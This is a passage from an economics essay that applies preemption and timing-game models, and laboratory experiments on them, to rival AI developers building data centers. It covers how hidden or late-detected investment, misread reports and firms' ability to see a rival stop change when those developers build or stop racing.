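| Profit with three investors | Dates of the five investments, in years |
|---|---|
| 300 | 8.38, 8.53, 8.68, 8.85, 9.03 |
| 308 | 8.35, 8.56, 8.56, 8.85, 9.03 |
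| 316 | 8.43, 8.43, 8.43, 8.85, 9.03 |

The top row has no cluster, yet all five firms invest within eight months, no longer than the fastest data center in the first section took to build. An outsider who dates projects to the nearest quarter could hardly tell the three rows apart. Whether profits are similar matters more for judging how crowded a build-out will be than whether they pass the exact cutoff.

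Similar profits also make it harder to recognize a race. If a rival's investment had no effect on a firm's profit, five identical firms would all invest at the same stand-alone time because they face the same prices. The compute market of 2026 may have been close to this case, since one more gigawatt does little to lower rents when every chip is taken. But if a developer uses its new compute to train a better model and win its rivals' customers, profits drop steeply from one investor to the next, and the theory predicts that investment dates spread out.

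An observer who knows the price path and believes that firms are playing this game can also infer profits from investment dates. If three firms invest, in years 10.98, 10.98 and 15.9, the last date implies that each firm earns 150 when three have invested. The second date then implies that each earns 300 when two have invested. A firm that has invested alone must earn between 300 and about 488, because a higher profit would have led one firm to invest before the others. If the dates did not result from a race, these inferences may be wrong.

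### More contenders than places

In all these examples, every firm eventually invests. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler note that the outcome changes when the market has room for fewer firms than want to enter. A firm that is left out gets nothing, so firms compete for the last place until it yields no profit.

Suppose the profits are again 440 and 300, but there is now a third firm, which would earn nothing if it invested third. The three firms then compete for two places. Both investments happen in year 7.9, when the price has just fallen enough for the second investor to break even, and every firm's payoff is zero. With only two firms, the investments would have come in years 10.1 and 13.0, and each investor's payoff would have been 577. An additional rival can therefore bring the two investments forward by about two and five years, even if it never builds anything.

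This may matter for AI, where several developers seem to believe that only a few of them will last. If they do believe this, they have reason to build much earlier than hardware prices would justify. An outsider who counts construction sites would miss the firms that have not started building but whose presence led others to build early.

### Other reasons for investing together

Economists had explained clustering in other ways before, and Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler set up their model so that none of those explanations applies.

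One explanation is coordination failure, in which two firms invest at once although each would have waited if it had known the other was investing. Suppose the two-firm market opens unexpectedly in year 11.4, after the race should have started. A firm that invests alone gets 611, its follower gets 577, and two firms that invest together get 545 each. Neither firm can be sure what the other will do. Steg shows that as the time between the firms' chances to invest shrinks, the probability that each firm invests at a given chance approaches (611 − 577)/(611 − 545), or about 52 percent. This repeats until at least one firm invests, so the chance that both invest together is about 35 percent.

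In Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's model, firms can't invest at the same time by accident. If several try to invest at once, a random draw picks one, and the others see the result before they decide again. Firms invest together only if they still want to after seeing a rival succeed. In *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, Riedel and Steg (2014) call such tie-breaking an ad hoc fix, because the risk of investing simultaneously is one of the main features of these situations. AI developers have no such draw. They negotiate privately for land, power and chips for months, so two of them could easily commit in the same month without knowing it.

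Firms may also invest at the same time because they benefit from each other's investments, as when more users make a network more valuable to everyone on it. *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption* (Mason and Weeds, 2009) models two firms that may benefit each other in this way. Under some conditions they can invest simultaneously, but there is always also an equilibrium in which they invest one after the other. Rival AI developers probably gain little in this way from each other's data centers, and they compete for the same power and chips.

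Learning is a more plausible cause. A developer that sees a rival commit tens of billions of dollars may conclude that the rival has good evidence of future demand, and invest too. But the chance to learn also gives each firm a reason to let another go first. *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (Dahl and Stokkereit, 2019) models a market in which the second firm learns from what happens to the first and pays less, while the first has the market to itself for a fixed time. With the parameters chosen in the paper, the firms race to invest first only when demand is in one of two separate ranges, and are otherwise reluctant to lead.

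These causes lead firms to behave differently. Firms that learn from a rival should invest after a delay, and should follow a well-informed rival more readily than a poorly informed one. After a coordination failure, at least one firm has reason to cancel or shrink its project if it still can. When preemption causes the cluster, firms neither learn from each other's investments nor regret their own.

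### Unequal firms

Unlike the firms in the model, AI developers are not identical. Google, for instance, pays much less for computing than a rival that buys from Nvidia.

*Sunk costs, entry and clustering* (Matros, Smirnov and Wait, 2024) examines three firms with different entry costs and finds no clustering if there is any cost difference between the two most efficient firms. When the differences are large, firms enter in order from lowest cost to highest, and the first enters sooner than it would with only one rival. In the numerical example above, by contrast, the third firm delayed the first investment. Whether an extra rival speeds up or slows down the first build-out therefore depends on how alike the firms are.

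The result applies to firms that invest at exactly the same moment. Two developers that break ground six weeks apart would not count, but that gap would hardly matter to a government tracking the growth of compute.

When firms are unequal, the strongest doesn't always invest first either. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2012), in *Inefficient Entry Order in Preemption Games*, consider one efficient firm and two weaker ones. If the efficient firm enters first, the weaker two may race hard for second place, leaving it alone in the market only briefly. If a weak firm enters first, the efficient firm has only one weak rival left and can wait for entry to become cheaper. The weak firm may then be alone for so long that it gains more from leading than the efficient firm would. This requires at least three firms, because with only two, the more efficient one always enters first. An early build-out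 therefore doesn't show that a developer has the lowest costs or the best prospects.

### Uncertain profits

The model also assumes that every firm knows its future profits. The previous section showed that uncertainty gives a single buyer a reason to wait. That reason is much weaker when the buyer has a rival, because a firm that waits for better information may lose the lead.

Mason and Weeds give formulas for the profit at which a firm should invest, with and without a rival. An illustrative calculation of how much the rival matters assumes a discount rate of 10 percent and profits that fluctuate without any trend. After the follower arrives, the leader keeps 80 percent of what it would earn alone, while the follower earns 50 percent. The break-even profit is the level that just pays the interest on the investment.

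| Yearly volatility of profit | A firm without rivals invests at | The leader of two rivals invests at |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.56 times break-even | 1.06 times break-even |
| 40 percent | 2.38 times break-even | 1.22 times break-even |
| 60 percent | 3.52 times break-even | 1.42 times break-even |

Without a rival, the profit a firm requires before investing grows without limit as uncertainty increases. The leader's required profit has an upper limit, which by their formula is the break-even profit divided by the leader's lasting advantage over the follower, measured as a share of the profit of a firm alone. In this example that share is 30 percent, so the limit is 3.3 times break-even. For some parameters, greater uncertainty makes the leader invest earlier. Once the leader has invested, the follower behaves like a firm without rivals and waits longer as uncertainty increases. Greater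 uncertainty can therefore widen the gap between the two investments.

These formulas assume that profits change without sudden jumps. *Equilibria in Continuous Time Preemption Games with Spectrally-Negative Markovian Payoffs* (Thijssen, 2012) allows sudden drops but excludes sudden rises, because a rise could carry profits past the point at which a firm meant to invest. Thijssen also finds that the pressure to preempt may be weaker in fast-moving markets. If firms have no time to sort out who goes first, each may hold back for fear that both will invest at once.

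Demand for compute sometimes rises suddenly, as chip rents did in spring 2026. A jump of that size could make a build-out worthwhile for several developers in the same month, and they would then announce projects almost together. The timing could reflect a shared response to better news about demand, a coordination failure, or both.

### Repeated building

A developer adds sites and buildings year after year, and it can respond to a rival by changing the size of its next project.

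*Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) covers two firms that can keep adding capacity. If each fixes its plan in advance and ignores what the other does, both invest whenever the price reaches a constant threshold. A monopolist's best rule has the same form, and waiting remains valuable to both firms. If they can respond to each other but still follow simple threshold rules, each tries to invest first, and the expected gain from every investment falls to zero, as under perfect competition. They can avoid this race if each knows that the other will respond to any unplanned expansion by building more too, because a firm then gains nothing from getting ahead. Seeing a rival's investments makes the race possible, but it also lets a firm punish a rival that starts one.

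*Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms that each make several investments in a market that grows unpredictably. If growth is fast relative to the interest rate, or demand is very volatile, the firms invest at the same time, on the date that is best for society. Otherwise their timing is worse for society, but for a broad range of realistic parameters they do not compete away their profits.

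AI developers had both fast growth and volatile demand in 2026. In the model, these conditions favor rivals investing at the same time without a wasteful race. But the model has only two firms, and the examples with three and five firms show how much each additional firm can change the outcome.

### Prices, queues and build time

The price in the model falls at the same rate however many firms buy. In practice, when several AI developers order at once, they push up the price of memory and lengthen the queue for turbines. The higher price discourages developers from buying when everyone else does, while the longer queue encourages them to order first. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler mention a 1994 model by Bulow and Klemperer in which a seller has a limited number of identical items. Each sale makes the remaining buyers willing to pay more, which can set off a frenzy of simultaneous purchases.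 This model is closer to the chip market of 2026 than one in which the price falls on schedule. If server prices are rising, as they were that year, buying early also means paying less, and several developers may buy at once for that reason alone.

Build time seems to matter less than one might expect if it is the same for everyone. Steg points out in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* that a well-known model with a construction delay is mathematically equivalent to the standard one. But when build times differ, a developer that needs 20 months has to commit a year before one that needs eight if both want to open on the same day. The gap between two sites' start dates may therefore be very different from the gap between their opening dates.

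Finally, the models treat investment as a single irreversible step, whereas a developer commits to a site in stages. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler cite Mills (1988) on the case where firms must invest in separate steps. Threatening to preempt a rival then costs money, and the firms can keep profits almost as high as a monopolist's. Clearing a field costs relatively little, so it should worry a rival less than finished halls with chips on order.

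## What changes when investment is hidden or seen late

The models in the previous section assume that a firm sees a rival's investment at once. But AI developers can sign contracts for land and chips in private, and an outsider may not notice a site until months after work begins. Secrecy protects a firm that moves early, because its rival can't respond to an investment it hasn't seen. However, a hidden investment also can't give the rival a reason to hold back.

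### Dates fixed in advance

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, considers two firms that learn of a cheaper way to make their product. The first to adopt it can earn a lot at the other's expense, but adopting more slowly costs less. Each firm fixes its adoption date at the start and can't change it when the other moves, so in effect neither sees the other invest.

We can apply this to the running example, where yearly profits are 440, 300 and 150 for one, two and three investors. We calculated the rows for hidden investment from Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's parameters; they are not results from their paper.

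| Case | Investment dates, in years | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, visible | 10.1, 13.0 | 577 each |
| Two firms, hidden | 11.4, 13.0 | 611, 577 |
| Three firms, visible | 10.98, 10.98, 15.9 | 216 each |
| Three firms, hidden | 11.4, 13.0, 15.9 | 305, 271, 216 |

When investment is hidden, each firm invests at the stand-alone time for its place in the order. With three firms, the investments no longer cluster. The first comes about five months later than it would among visible rivals, and the second comes two years later. This leaves the first two firms better off and the third no worse off.

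Preemption is worthwhile only if the rival notices in time and delays its own investment. In the visible two-firm race, the follower would jump ahead because it would rather have 611 than 577. If the rival can't see this happen, it invests in year 11.4 as planned. The two would then share the market from the start, and the firm that jumped ahead would get only 545.

*Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) extends the result to any number of firms. If each adoption makes the next one less valuable, identical firms adopt one after another, even when there are infinitely many of them. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler cite a related 1984 model by Gilbert and Harris, in which firms add capacity in large steps. Firms in that model earn positive profits if they can't see each other invest, but if two firms can, there are equilibria in which competition eliminates the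 whole gain.

### Who goes first

The calculation above doesn't explain how two identical firms decide which one invests in year 11.4. If one is known to have power for its site earlier, for example, both might expect it to lead. Without a difference like this, they could easily choose the same date.

There is also an equilibrium in which both firms follow the same rule and choose their dates at random. At every date between 11.4 and 13.0 years, the profit a firm expects from investing must just equal what it would save by waiting a little longer. In the example, this means that the probability that a firm has invested by year t is:

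F(t) = (440 − 6,800 × e^(−0.24t)) / 140

Each firm then expects a payoff of 577, the same as in the visible race, so hiding gains them nothing. The two investments are about six months apart on average, whereas visible rivals would invest almost three years apart. The hidden investments have a 29 percent chance of coming within three months of each other.

Secrecy can therefore spread investments out or bring them together. It removes the three-firm cluster if each firm knows its place in the order, but it makes two firms more likely to invest at nearly the same time if they don't know who will lead.

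### Detection delay and build time

A data center is hidden for a while and then becomes visible. Suppose a developer takes 24 months to build one, and a rival that builds at the same speed starts its own the day it detects the site.

| Rival detects the site | Warning time | Rival's site opens | Developer is alone for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 21 months | Month 27 | 3 months |
| Month 12 | 12 months | Month 36 | 12 months |
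| Month 24, at completion | None | Month 48 | 24 months |

The developer is alone for as long as its rival has not detected the investment, so each month of concealment gives the developer another month alone and its rival a month less warning.

In practice the rival may build faster or slower, and it may need time to decide and to find land and power. The lead is then:

lead = detection delay + rival's preparation time + rival's build time − developer's build time

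If the rival needs six months to prepare before building, a developer whose site is detected in month 3 has nine months alone instead of three. A rival that could start at once and build in 16 months, as at Abilene, would open in month 19, five months before the developer. The developer would have to hide its site for more than eight months to open before this rival.

A rival may also prefer to wait after detecting a site. The follower in the visible two-firm race waits almost three years anyway, so detecting the first investment a year late would not change when it invests. Concealment lengthens a developer's lead only when the rival would otherwise have responded sooner, for instance if the new site lets the developer take the rival's customers.

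Late discovery does more harm to a rival that is about to build. Suppose one firm invests in year 10.1 and the other, not having noticed, invests almost immediately afterward. If neither can turn back, each gets a payoff of about 450 instead of 577. For a data center, the loss depends on how far the second project has progressed. A developer that learns of its rival's site after three months may have done little more than clear land, and can stop at low cost. After 24 months, it may have a finished building and chips on order. A longer detection delay therefore gives two developers more time to commit to projects that at least one would have postponed.

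### Secret progress and rivals that may not exist

A developer can often see a rival's data center but not how well the rival's research is going. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study a race between two firms in which each makes progress in random jumps that the other can't see. They find that the firms are more likely to duplicate each other's work early in the race and to preempt each other late. They also find that stronger patent rights don't necessarily lead firms to reveal more of their inventions.

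Suppose a rival makes one breakthrough every two years on average and keeps each one secret. After a year without news, there is a 39 percent chance that it has had at least one. After three years, the chance is 78 percent. If the rival would have acted on a breakthrough immediately, three years without news would suggest that it hadn't had one. A developer therefore needs to know how its rival would respond to a breakthrough before it can draw conclusions from a lack of news.

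Hendricks's *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* models two firms, neither of which knows how innovative the other is or how profitable the technology will be. In this model, firms always gain something from delaying adoption, and early and late adopters earn different returns. The race that leaves both visible firms with 577 depends on neither firm having such uncertainty.

A firm may not know whether it has a rival. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler mention a 2011 model of this situation by Bobtcheff and Mariotti. To get a rough idea of how much the doubt matters, suppose that any investment in the two-firm example is visible once it is made, but each firm believes there is only a 50 percent chance that the other exists. As long as nobody invests, each firm becomes more confident that it is alone and has less and less reason to hurry.

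| Chance that a rival exists | When a firm plans to make the first investment |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | Year 11.4 |
| 50 percent | Between years 10.5 and 11.4 |
| 90 percent | Between years 10.2 and 11.4 |
| 100 percent | Year 10.1 |

A firm that thinks it is 50 percent likely to have a rival has an even chance of planning to invest by year 10.6, more than nine months earlier than if it knew it had no rival. Suspecting a rival that doesn't exist can bring an investment forward almost as much as facing a real one. Similarly, a government that suspects another country of building a secret data center may hurry its own project even if it has found no site.

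### When the observer can make a mistake

An observer may see an AI data center in time but mistake it for a warehouse or misjudge its capacity. In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), Bagwell argued that even a tiny chance of error can destroy the advantage of moving first.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Developer A builds either a large or a small site. Developer B then receives a report of its size that is right 99 percent of the time, and chooses the size of its own site. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

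| | B builds small | B builds large |
|---|---|---|
| A builds large | 10, 4 | 6, 2 |
| A builds small | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If the report were always right, A would build large. B would see this and build small, and A would get 10. If A built small instead, B would build large, and A would get only 8.

Suppose that the report is sometimes wrong and that B is certain A will build large. If B receives a report that A's site is small, B will conclude that the report is mistaken and still build small. A can then raise its payoff from 10 to 12 by building small, because B's choice won't change. A would therefore not build large as B expects, so the plan is not an equilibrium.

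In the only equilibrium where neither developer randomizes, A builds small and B builds large. A's payoff is 8, the same as if B received no report. This result holds for any chance of error, however small, as long as B could receive either report whatever A has done.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) by showing that there is also an equilibrium with some randomness in which the first mover keeps almost all of its advantage. They argued that we should expect this equilibrium. In the example, A builds large 99 percent of the time. B always builds small after a report of a large site. A report of a small site is equally likely to be true or mistaken, and B builds small 49 percent of the time after receiving one. A's payoff is 9.98, and it approaches 10 as the reports become more accurate.

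The two papers therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Bagwell's equilibrium requires B to ignore a report that is right 99 percent of the time, which seems implausible when B can order another satellite image. The next section covers laboratory experiments on how people behave in such games.

A developer sometimes wants its rivals to see its investment. If it hopes to discourage them from building, it needs them to believe that its own site is real and large, so it has good reason to publish permits, photographs and contracts, and perhaps to exaggerate. If it wants a long period alone, it has reason to hide this evidence and perhaps to understate the site's size.

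### Seeing a rival stop

The delays discussed so far involve a rival starting something. Fudenberg and Koh published two papers in 2026 about rivals that might stop or slow down. In both, they model a technology's capability and the restraint of the firms developing it. They don't model data centers, so their results apply to compute only by analogy.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms developing a dangerous technology. Both advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. While the more advanced firm keeps going, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

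If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain level of technology. At that level, the extra profit from going further no longer justifies the risk, even for a firm whose rival stands still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news that a firm has stopped arrives after a random delay. Until the news arrives, the firm that has stopped falls behind while the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Equilibria in which both firms stop may also exist.

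In their simplest example, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as it advances and shrinks at a rate β as its rival advances. The yearly risk of disaster is λ, and r is the discount rate. Endless racing is an equilibrium if news arrives at a rate below:

rα / (λ − α + β)

The paper uses r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, which gives a rate of 1/15. If we read the rates as yearly, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years. Stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit, racing forever is worth 1.2 times, and stopping alone is worth 0.7 times if the rival never finds out.

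The same formula gives an average delay of six years at a lower risk of 0.55. A higher risk makes it easier to stop, because it lowers the value of racing on more than the value of stopping first. Both limits are far longer than most data centers take to build. But Fudenberg and Koh chose the parameters for illustration, and a risk of 1 means disaster would strike within a year on average.

When each firm quickly learns what the other is doing, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, although they may go somewhat past the limit. Each would like the other to stop first, so that it can get further ahead before it learns of the stop and follows. Because the delay is short, this advantage is small, and waiting for it steadily harms both firms, since both keep advancing and the risk continues.

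Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on how far, on average, the firms go past the safe level. In the same example, the limit is about 15 days of extra development if news takes a day on average, and about nine months if it takes ten days. The limit holds in every equilibrium, so the actual overshoot may be much smaller.

### When faster detection makes stopping harder

The results change if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. Stopping is then riskier, because the rival may see the stop and carry on. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds that the rival is willing to stop at all.

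Two rival firms can both stop racing on a known date without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it hears. Faster news helps the firm that stops first, because a willing rival responds sooner. But it also gives firms a reason to break a plan to stop together. If proof that its rival has stopped would arrive quickly, a firm loses little by racing until it comes, but if both firms do this, neither stops.

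In the paper's example, take odds of 0.09, which correspond to an 8 percent chance that the rival is willing to stop:

| Average delay | What firms that are willing to stop do |
|---|---|
| Three years | They may stop together, or race forever |
| One year | They race forever in every equilibrium |
| Three months | They may stop together, and stopping first can also pay |

The middle range covers average delays from a little under seven months to about 2.3 years. A monitoring system that cut the average delay from three years to one would therefore remove the only chance of stopping. Cutting it further to three months would restore that chance and make endless racing less likely than before.

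So little trust is enough for cooperation here only because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. If trust is below about 5 percent, a firm won't stop even when detection is immediate. With more trust than in the table, faster detection is less of a problem, and the chance that two willing firms both race forever falls with the square of the odds.

The models also assume that stopping is permanent. A developer that stops building a data center can usually resume, as with the second phase of Microsoft's site in Wisconsin. Fudenberg and Koh note that their limit on the race no longer holds if firms can restart. The threat to resume could sustain a longer race, but it could also support an earlier stop, because each firm would know that if it cheated, its rival could start again.

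### A lead built in secret

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is lower than a firm's top development speed of 1. There is no risk of disaster unless the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, in which case both firms face it. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing together at speed g.

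In one version of the model, a new AI system stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time L, and only then does the company deploy it. Before deployment it brings neither profit nor risk, and the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains 1 − g on its rival for each unit of time until the rival finds out. By then, its hidden lead is:

L × (1 − g)

The rival can race in response, but it can't go faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap. The earlier data center example is similar. The rival did nothing until it detected the site (g = 0), so the lead equaled the full detection delay. If the rival had been building at half speed all along, the lead would have been half as long.

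Whether firms pace themselves depends on the danger as well as on the delay before they see each other's investment. When the danger is low, both firms do better by racing, so even full transparency doesn't help. When the danger is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace however long the delay. In between, they can do so only if the delay is short enough that the gain from a secret lead is no greater than the loss from the race that follows.

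The next table shows the longest workable delay under the paper's formula, assuming the risk is constant once technology is ahead of safety. The other parameters come from one of the paper's examples: α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The rates aren't yearly, so the delay is in the model's own units of time.

| Risk of disaster per unit of time | Longest delay at which firms can pace themselves |
|---|---|
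| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

A firm that races for 0.20 units of time while its rival stands still increases its profit by about half, and one that does so for 0.61 units more than triples its profit. The firms may race even where pacing is possible, because racing is an equilibrium at any delay in this version of the model.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their progress before they deploy it. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, could work inside each company and report on systems the public hasn't seen. Observing data centers from outside can't replace these reports. Satellite images may show that a developer has stopped building, but it can keep training more capable models in the data centers it already has.

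## Laboratory experiments on timing and observation

The models in the last two sections assume that each firm works out what its rivals will do and acts accordingly. Economists have tested parts of this reasoning by having volunteers, mostly students, play simplified versions of the games for small sums of money. The volunteers usually responded to competition and visibility in the direction the theory predicts, but they often acted sooner than predicted.

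### How much a rival speeds up investment

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) had 72 students watch the value of an investment change on a screen. It started at 50 and rose or fell by 3 percent every fifth of a second, with a slight tendency to rise. Each student had a private cost between 50 and 80 and could invest whenever the value was above it, earning the difference. The opportunity could vanish at any moment. It lasted about half a minute on average in one setting and a little over a minute in the other, where waiting was therefore more attractive.

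The students played 10 rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three where only the first to invest earned anything, then 10 more alone. In theory, a student with a cost of 60 and no rivals should wait until the value reaches about 90 in the shorter setting and 108 in the longer one. With two rivals, the same student should invest when the value reaches 67 or a little less in both settings.

In groups of three, the median investment was made at a value of 66 or 67, close to the prediction. Students investing alone did so at a median of about 80 in the shorter setting and 87 in the longer one, mostly well below the prediction. Competition therefore sped up investment by less than the theory implies, because students without rivals already invested too early. The longer setting made students investing alone wait for a higher value but had no detectable effect on groups. This agrees with the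 earlier result that a rival removes most of the value of waiting under uncertainty.

The student with the lowest cost won about 80 percent of the time, and the student with the highest cost won less than 5 percent of the time. Upsets mostly happened when costs were close.

With practice, the groups became hastier. Students tended to invest once the value exceeded their cost by a fixed margin, whatever that cost was. The margin started at 7 to 8 points, which is about right if everyone follows such a rule. It then shrank by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round. That trend implies margins of roughly 4 points in the shorter setting and 3 in the longer one by the last round. Against the rivals the students actually faced, the best fixed margin was 7.5 points.

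Students didn't learn whether a rival had invested until the round was over, and losers got nothing. The experiment therefore tests how people act when they fear being beaten, not how they respond to a rival they can see. It also can't produce a cluster of investments, since there is no reward for coming second. The closest case in the theory is a market with room for fewer firms than want to enter.

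### When players can see each other move

*Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) directly compared visible and hidden moves. Players sold an asset instead of buying one, but the choice is similar. In their slides, Brunnermeier and Morgan introduce the choice with the example of a firm that waits for production costs to fall while a rival may enter first.

The experiment had 192 subjects in 16 sessions, playing in groups of six. The asset's price rose by 2 percent every half second. At a random point its true value stopped growing, and each player got a message about this after a random delay of up to 90 periods. The first three to sell received the current price, and the other three received only the lower true value. A player who had the message therefore gained by waiting only if fewer than three others sold first.

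Players saw each sale as it happened in some sessions but not in others. The table shows averages for the last 25 of 45 rounds, measured in periods of about half a second.

| | Hidden: predicted | Hidden: observed | Visible: predicted | Visible: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seller's wait after the message | 23 | 7.0 | 14 | 6.6 |
| Gap between first and second sale | 13 | 23.5 | 1 | 4.2 |
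| Gap between second and third sale | 13 | 15.5 | 1 | 1.9 |

When sales were visible, the second seller followed the first within about two seconds, compared with twelve seconds when sales were hidden. The first seller waited almost equally long in both cases, although the theory predicts a shorter wait when sales are visible. The experiment had only four sessions with visible sales and six comparable sessions with hidden sales, so it could have missed a modest effect.

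Most first sellers waited much less than predicted. Part of the gap comes from measuring only first sellers, who are likely to be among the less patient players. But in over 10 percent of rounds in these two treatments, three players sold before the true value had stopped growing, which should never happen under the theory.

The cluster has a different cause from the one in Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's model. When the first player sells, the others learn that someone has received the message, so they know that the price is too high and that only two places are left. The AI equivalent would be a build-out from which rivals learn good news about demand when there is room for only a few developers. If rivals already know everything the first developer knows, the experiment gives little reason to expect them to follow within days.

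Brunnermeier and Morgan also ran hidden sessions in which all players got the message within 50 periods of each other instead of 90. The first seller's average wait fell from 7.0 to 4.0 periods. Players had less reason to wait when they knew that the others would soon have the same information.

In pilot sessions, students playing for only about $15 listened for mouse clicks to work out when their rivals were selling. Brunnermeier and Morgan therefore hid the sales by having players hold the pointer over a button instead of clicking.

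A later paper, *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*, repeated the hidden game with two groups of subjects. Players again sold too early at first but came closer to the prediction with practice, whereas the students in the investment race had moved away from it. Players also sold sooner when the game unfolded in real time than when they had to fix their selling time in advance. If developers behave the same way, a company that reviews its plans every week may build earlier than one that commits to a schedule, even with the same information.

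People are not impatient in every timing game. In *War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010), players ran firms in an overcrowded market, and each wanted a rival to leave first. Across 3,800 contests, players left at close to the predicted times, and the less efficient firms were usually the ones to leave.

How often people imitate others also depends on how many of the others' choices they can see. Kariv reports in *An Experimental Test of Observational Learning under Imperfect Information* that subjects who could see only some of the earlier choices imitated them much less often than subjects who saw them all, and less often than the theory predicts. The subjects did not choose when to act, but the result suggests that a developer that knows of only a few of its rivals' sites may be slow to treat them as evidence of demand.

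### When reports are sometimes wrong

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim that even a tiny chance of error can destroy the advantage of moving first. Their 142 subjects played a game with the same structure as the previous section's example of large and small sites. We call the choices "large" and "small" here, but the subjects saw only letters. Payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

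| | Follower chooses small | Follower chooses large |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses large | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses small | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the report on the outside would be true. The follower read the report and made a choice before opening the envelope. Reports were wrong 1 percent of the time in some sessions and 10 percent in others. In a third version, the follower saw the leader's choice directly. Players changed partners every round.

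If reports can be wrong, the leader chooses small and the follower chooses large in Bagwell's equilibrium. These choices are reversed when the leader keeps its advantage.

| Chance of a wrong report | Leaders choosing large, first round | Leaders choosing large, last round | Leader kept its advantage, all rounds | Bagwell's outcome, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (5 rounds) | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69 percent | 22 percent |
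| 1 percent (5 rounds) | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74 percent | 13 percent |
| 10 percent (5 rounds) | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 percent (10 rounds) | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61 percent | 24 percent |

The first mover's advantage survived. With experience, most leaders chose large even when one report in ten was wrong, because followers believed the reports. Over all the rounds with unreliable reports, followers received a report of "large" 212 times. They chose large in response, as Bagwell's equilibrium requires, only 16 times. Leaders learned that followers would give way and took advantage of it.

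Huck and Müller saw subjects in the error-free version get bored after two rounds, and some then seemed to change their choices just for variety. The slightly better result with 1 percent error therefore doesn't mean that errors help the leader.

Van Damme and Hurkens's alternative equilibrium, in which the leader chooses large almost every time, fits the experienced players' behavior better. Leaders' choices in the last rounds were statistically compatible with it, though the groups were small. The equilibrium also predicts that followers sometimes treat a report of "small" as a mistake, but too few followers received that report to test this.

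When reports were wrong 10 percent of the time, only 10 of 31 inexperienced leaders chose large in the first round. Fear may explain this better than Bagwell's logic does. Two leaders who almost always chose small said afterward that it seemed less risky because it avoided the worst payoff, 1.60 marks. This caution may matter for AI because a developer commits to a gigawatt site only a few times and doesn't get ten practice rounds. A developer that doubts whether its rivals will recognize a large site may hold back the first time, even though experienced players wouldn't.

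The journal version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* covers four variants of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. Huck and Müller add in the working paper that leaders who can choose among many sizes might keep only part of their advantage. This caveat may apply to AI developers, who can choose almost any size for a data center.

### When looking costs money

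An accurate report may also cost something, as satellite images and analysts do. In theory, even a small cost can destroy the leader's advantage. A follower who is certain what the leader will do has no reason to pay to look, and a leader who knows that nobody is looking can't influence the follower. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, attribute this result to Várdy but argue that it rarely applies in practice, because a follower usually has some doubt about the leader's plans or good sense. The follower will therefore pay something to find out what the leader did, so the leader's choice can influence it again.

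Morgan and Várdy (2004) studied this problem in the laboratory in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*. Their later theoretical paper, *The Fragility of Commitment*, confirms that a small observation cost removes the leader's advantage when players are perfectly rational, but finds that the advantage returns if players sometimes make mistakes. The followers in Huck and Müller's experiment got their reports free, so their trust in those reports doesn't show how much they would have paid for them.

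The leader may not know whether the follower is watching. In an example by Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, where neither side randomizes, the leader commits to a large output only if there is at least a 75 percent chance that the follower can see it, and doesn't commit below 67 percent. By analogy, a developer that wants to discourage a rival has to be fairly sure that the rival is watching.

A follower may gain by refusing to look at the leader's choice. If Huck and Müller's leaders had known that the follower couldn't see their choice, they couldn't have expected choosing large to make the follower give way. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009), players in a bargaining game could commit to not seeing the other side's demand. They learned to do so, but only after a long time. An AI developer would struggle to make such a commitment because it can't easily prove that it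 isn't looking at satellite images.

### From students to AI developers

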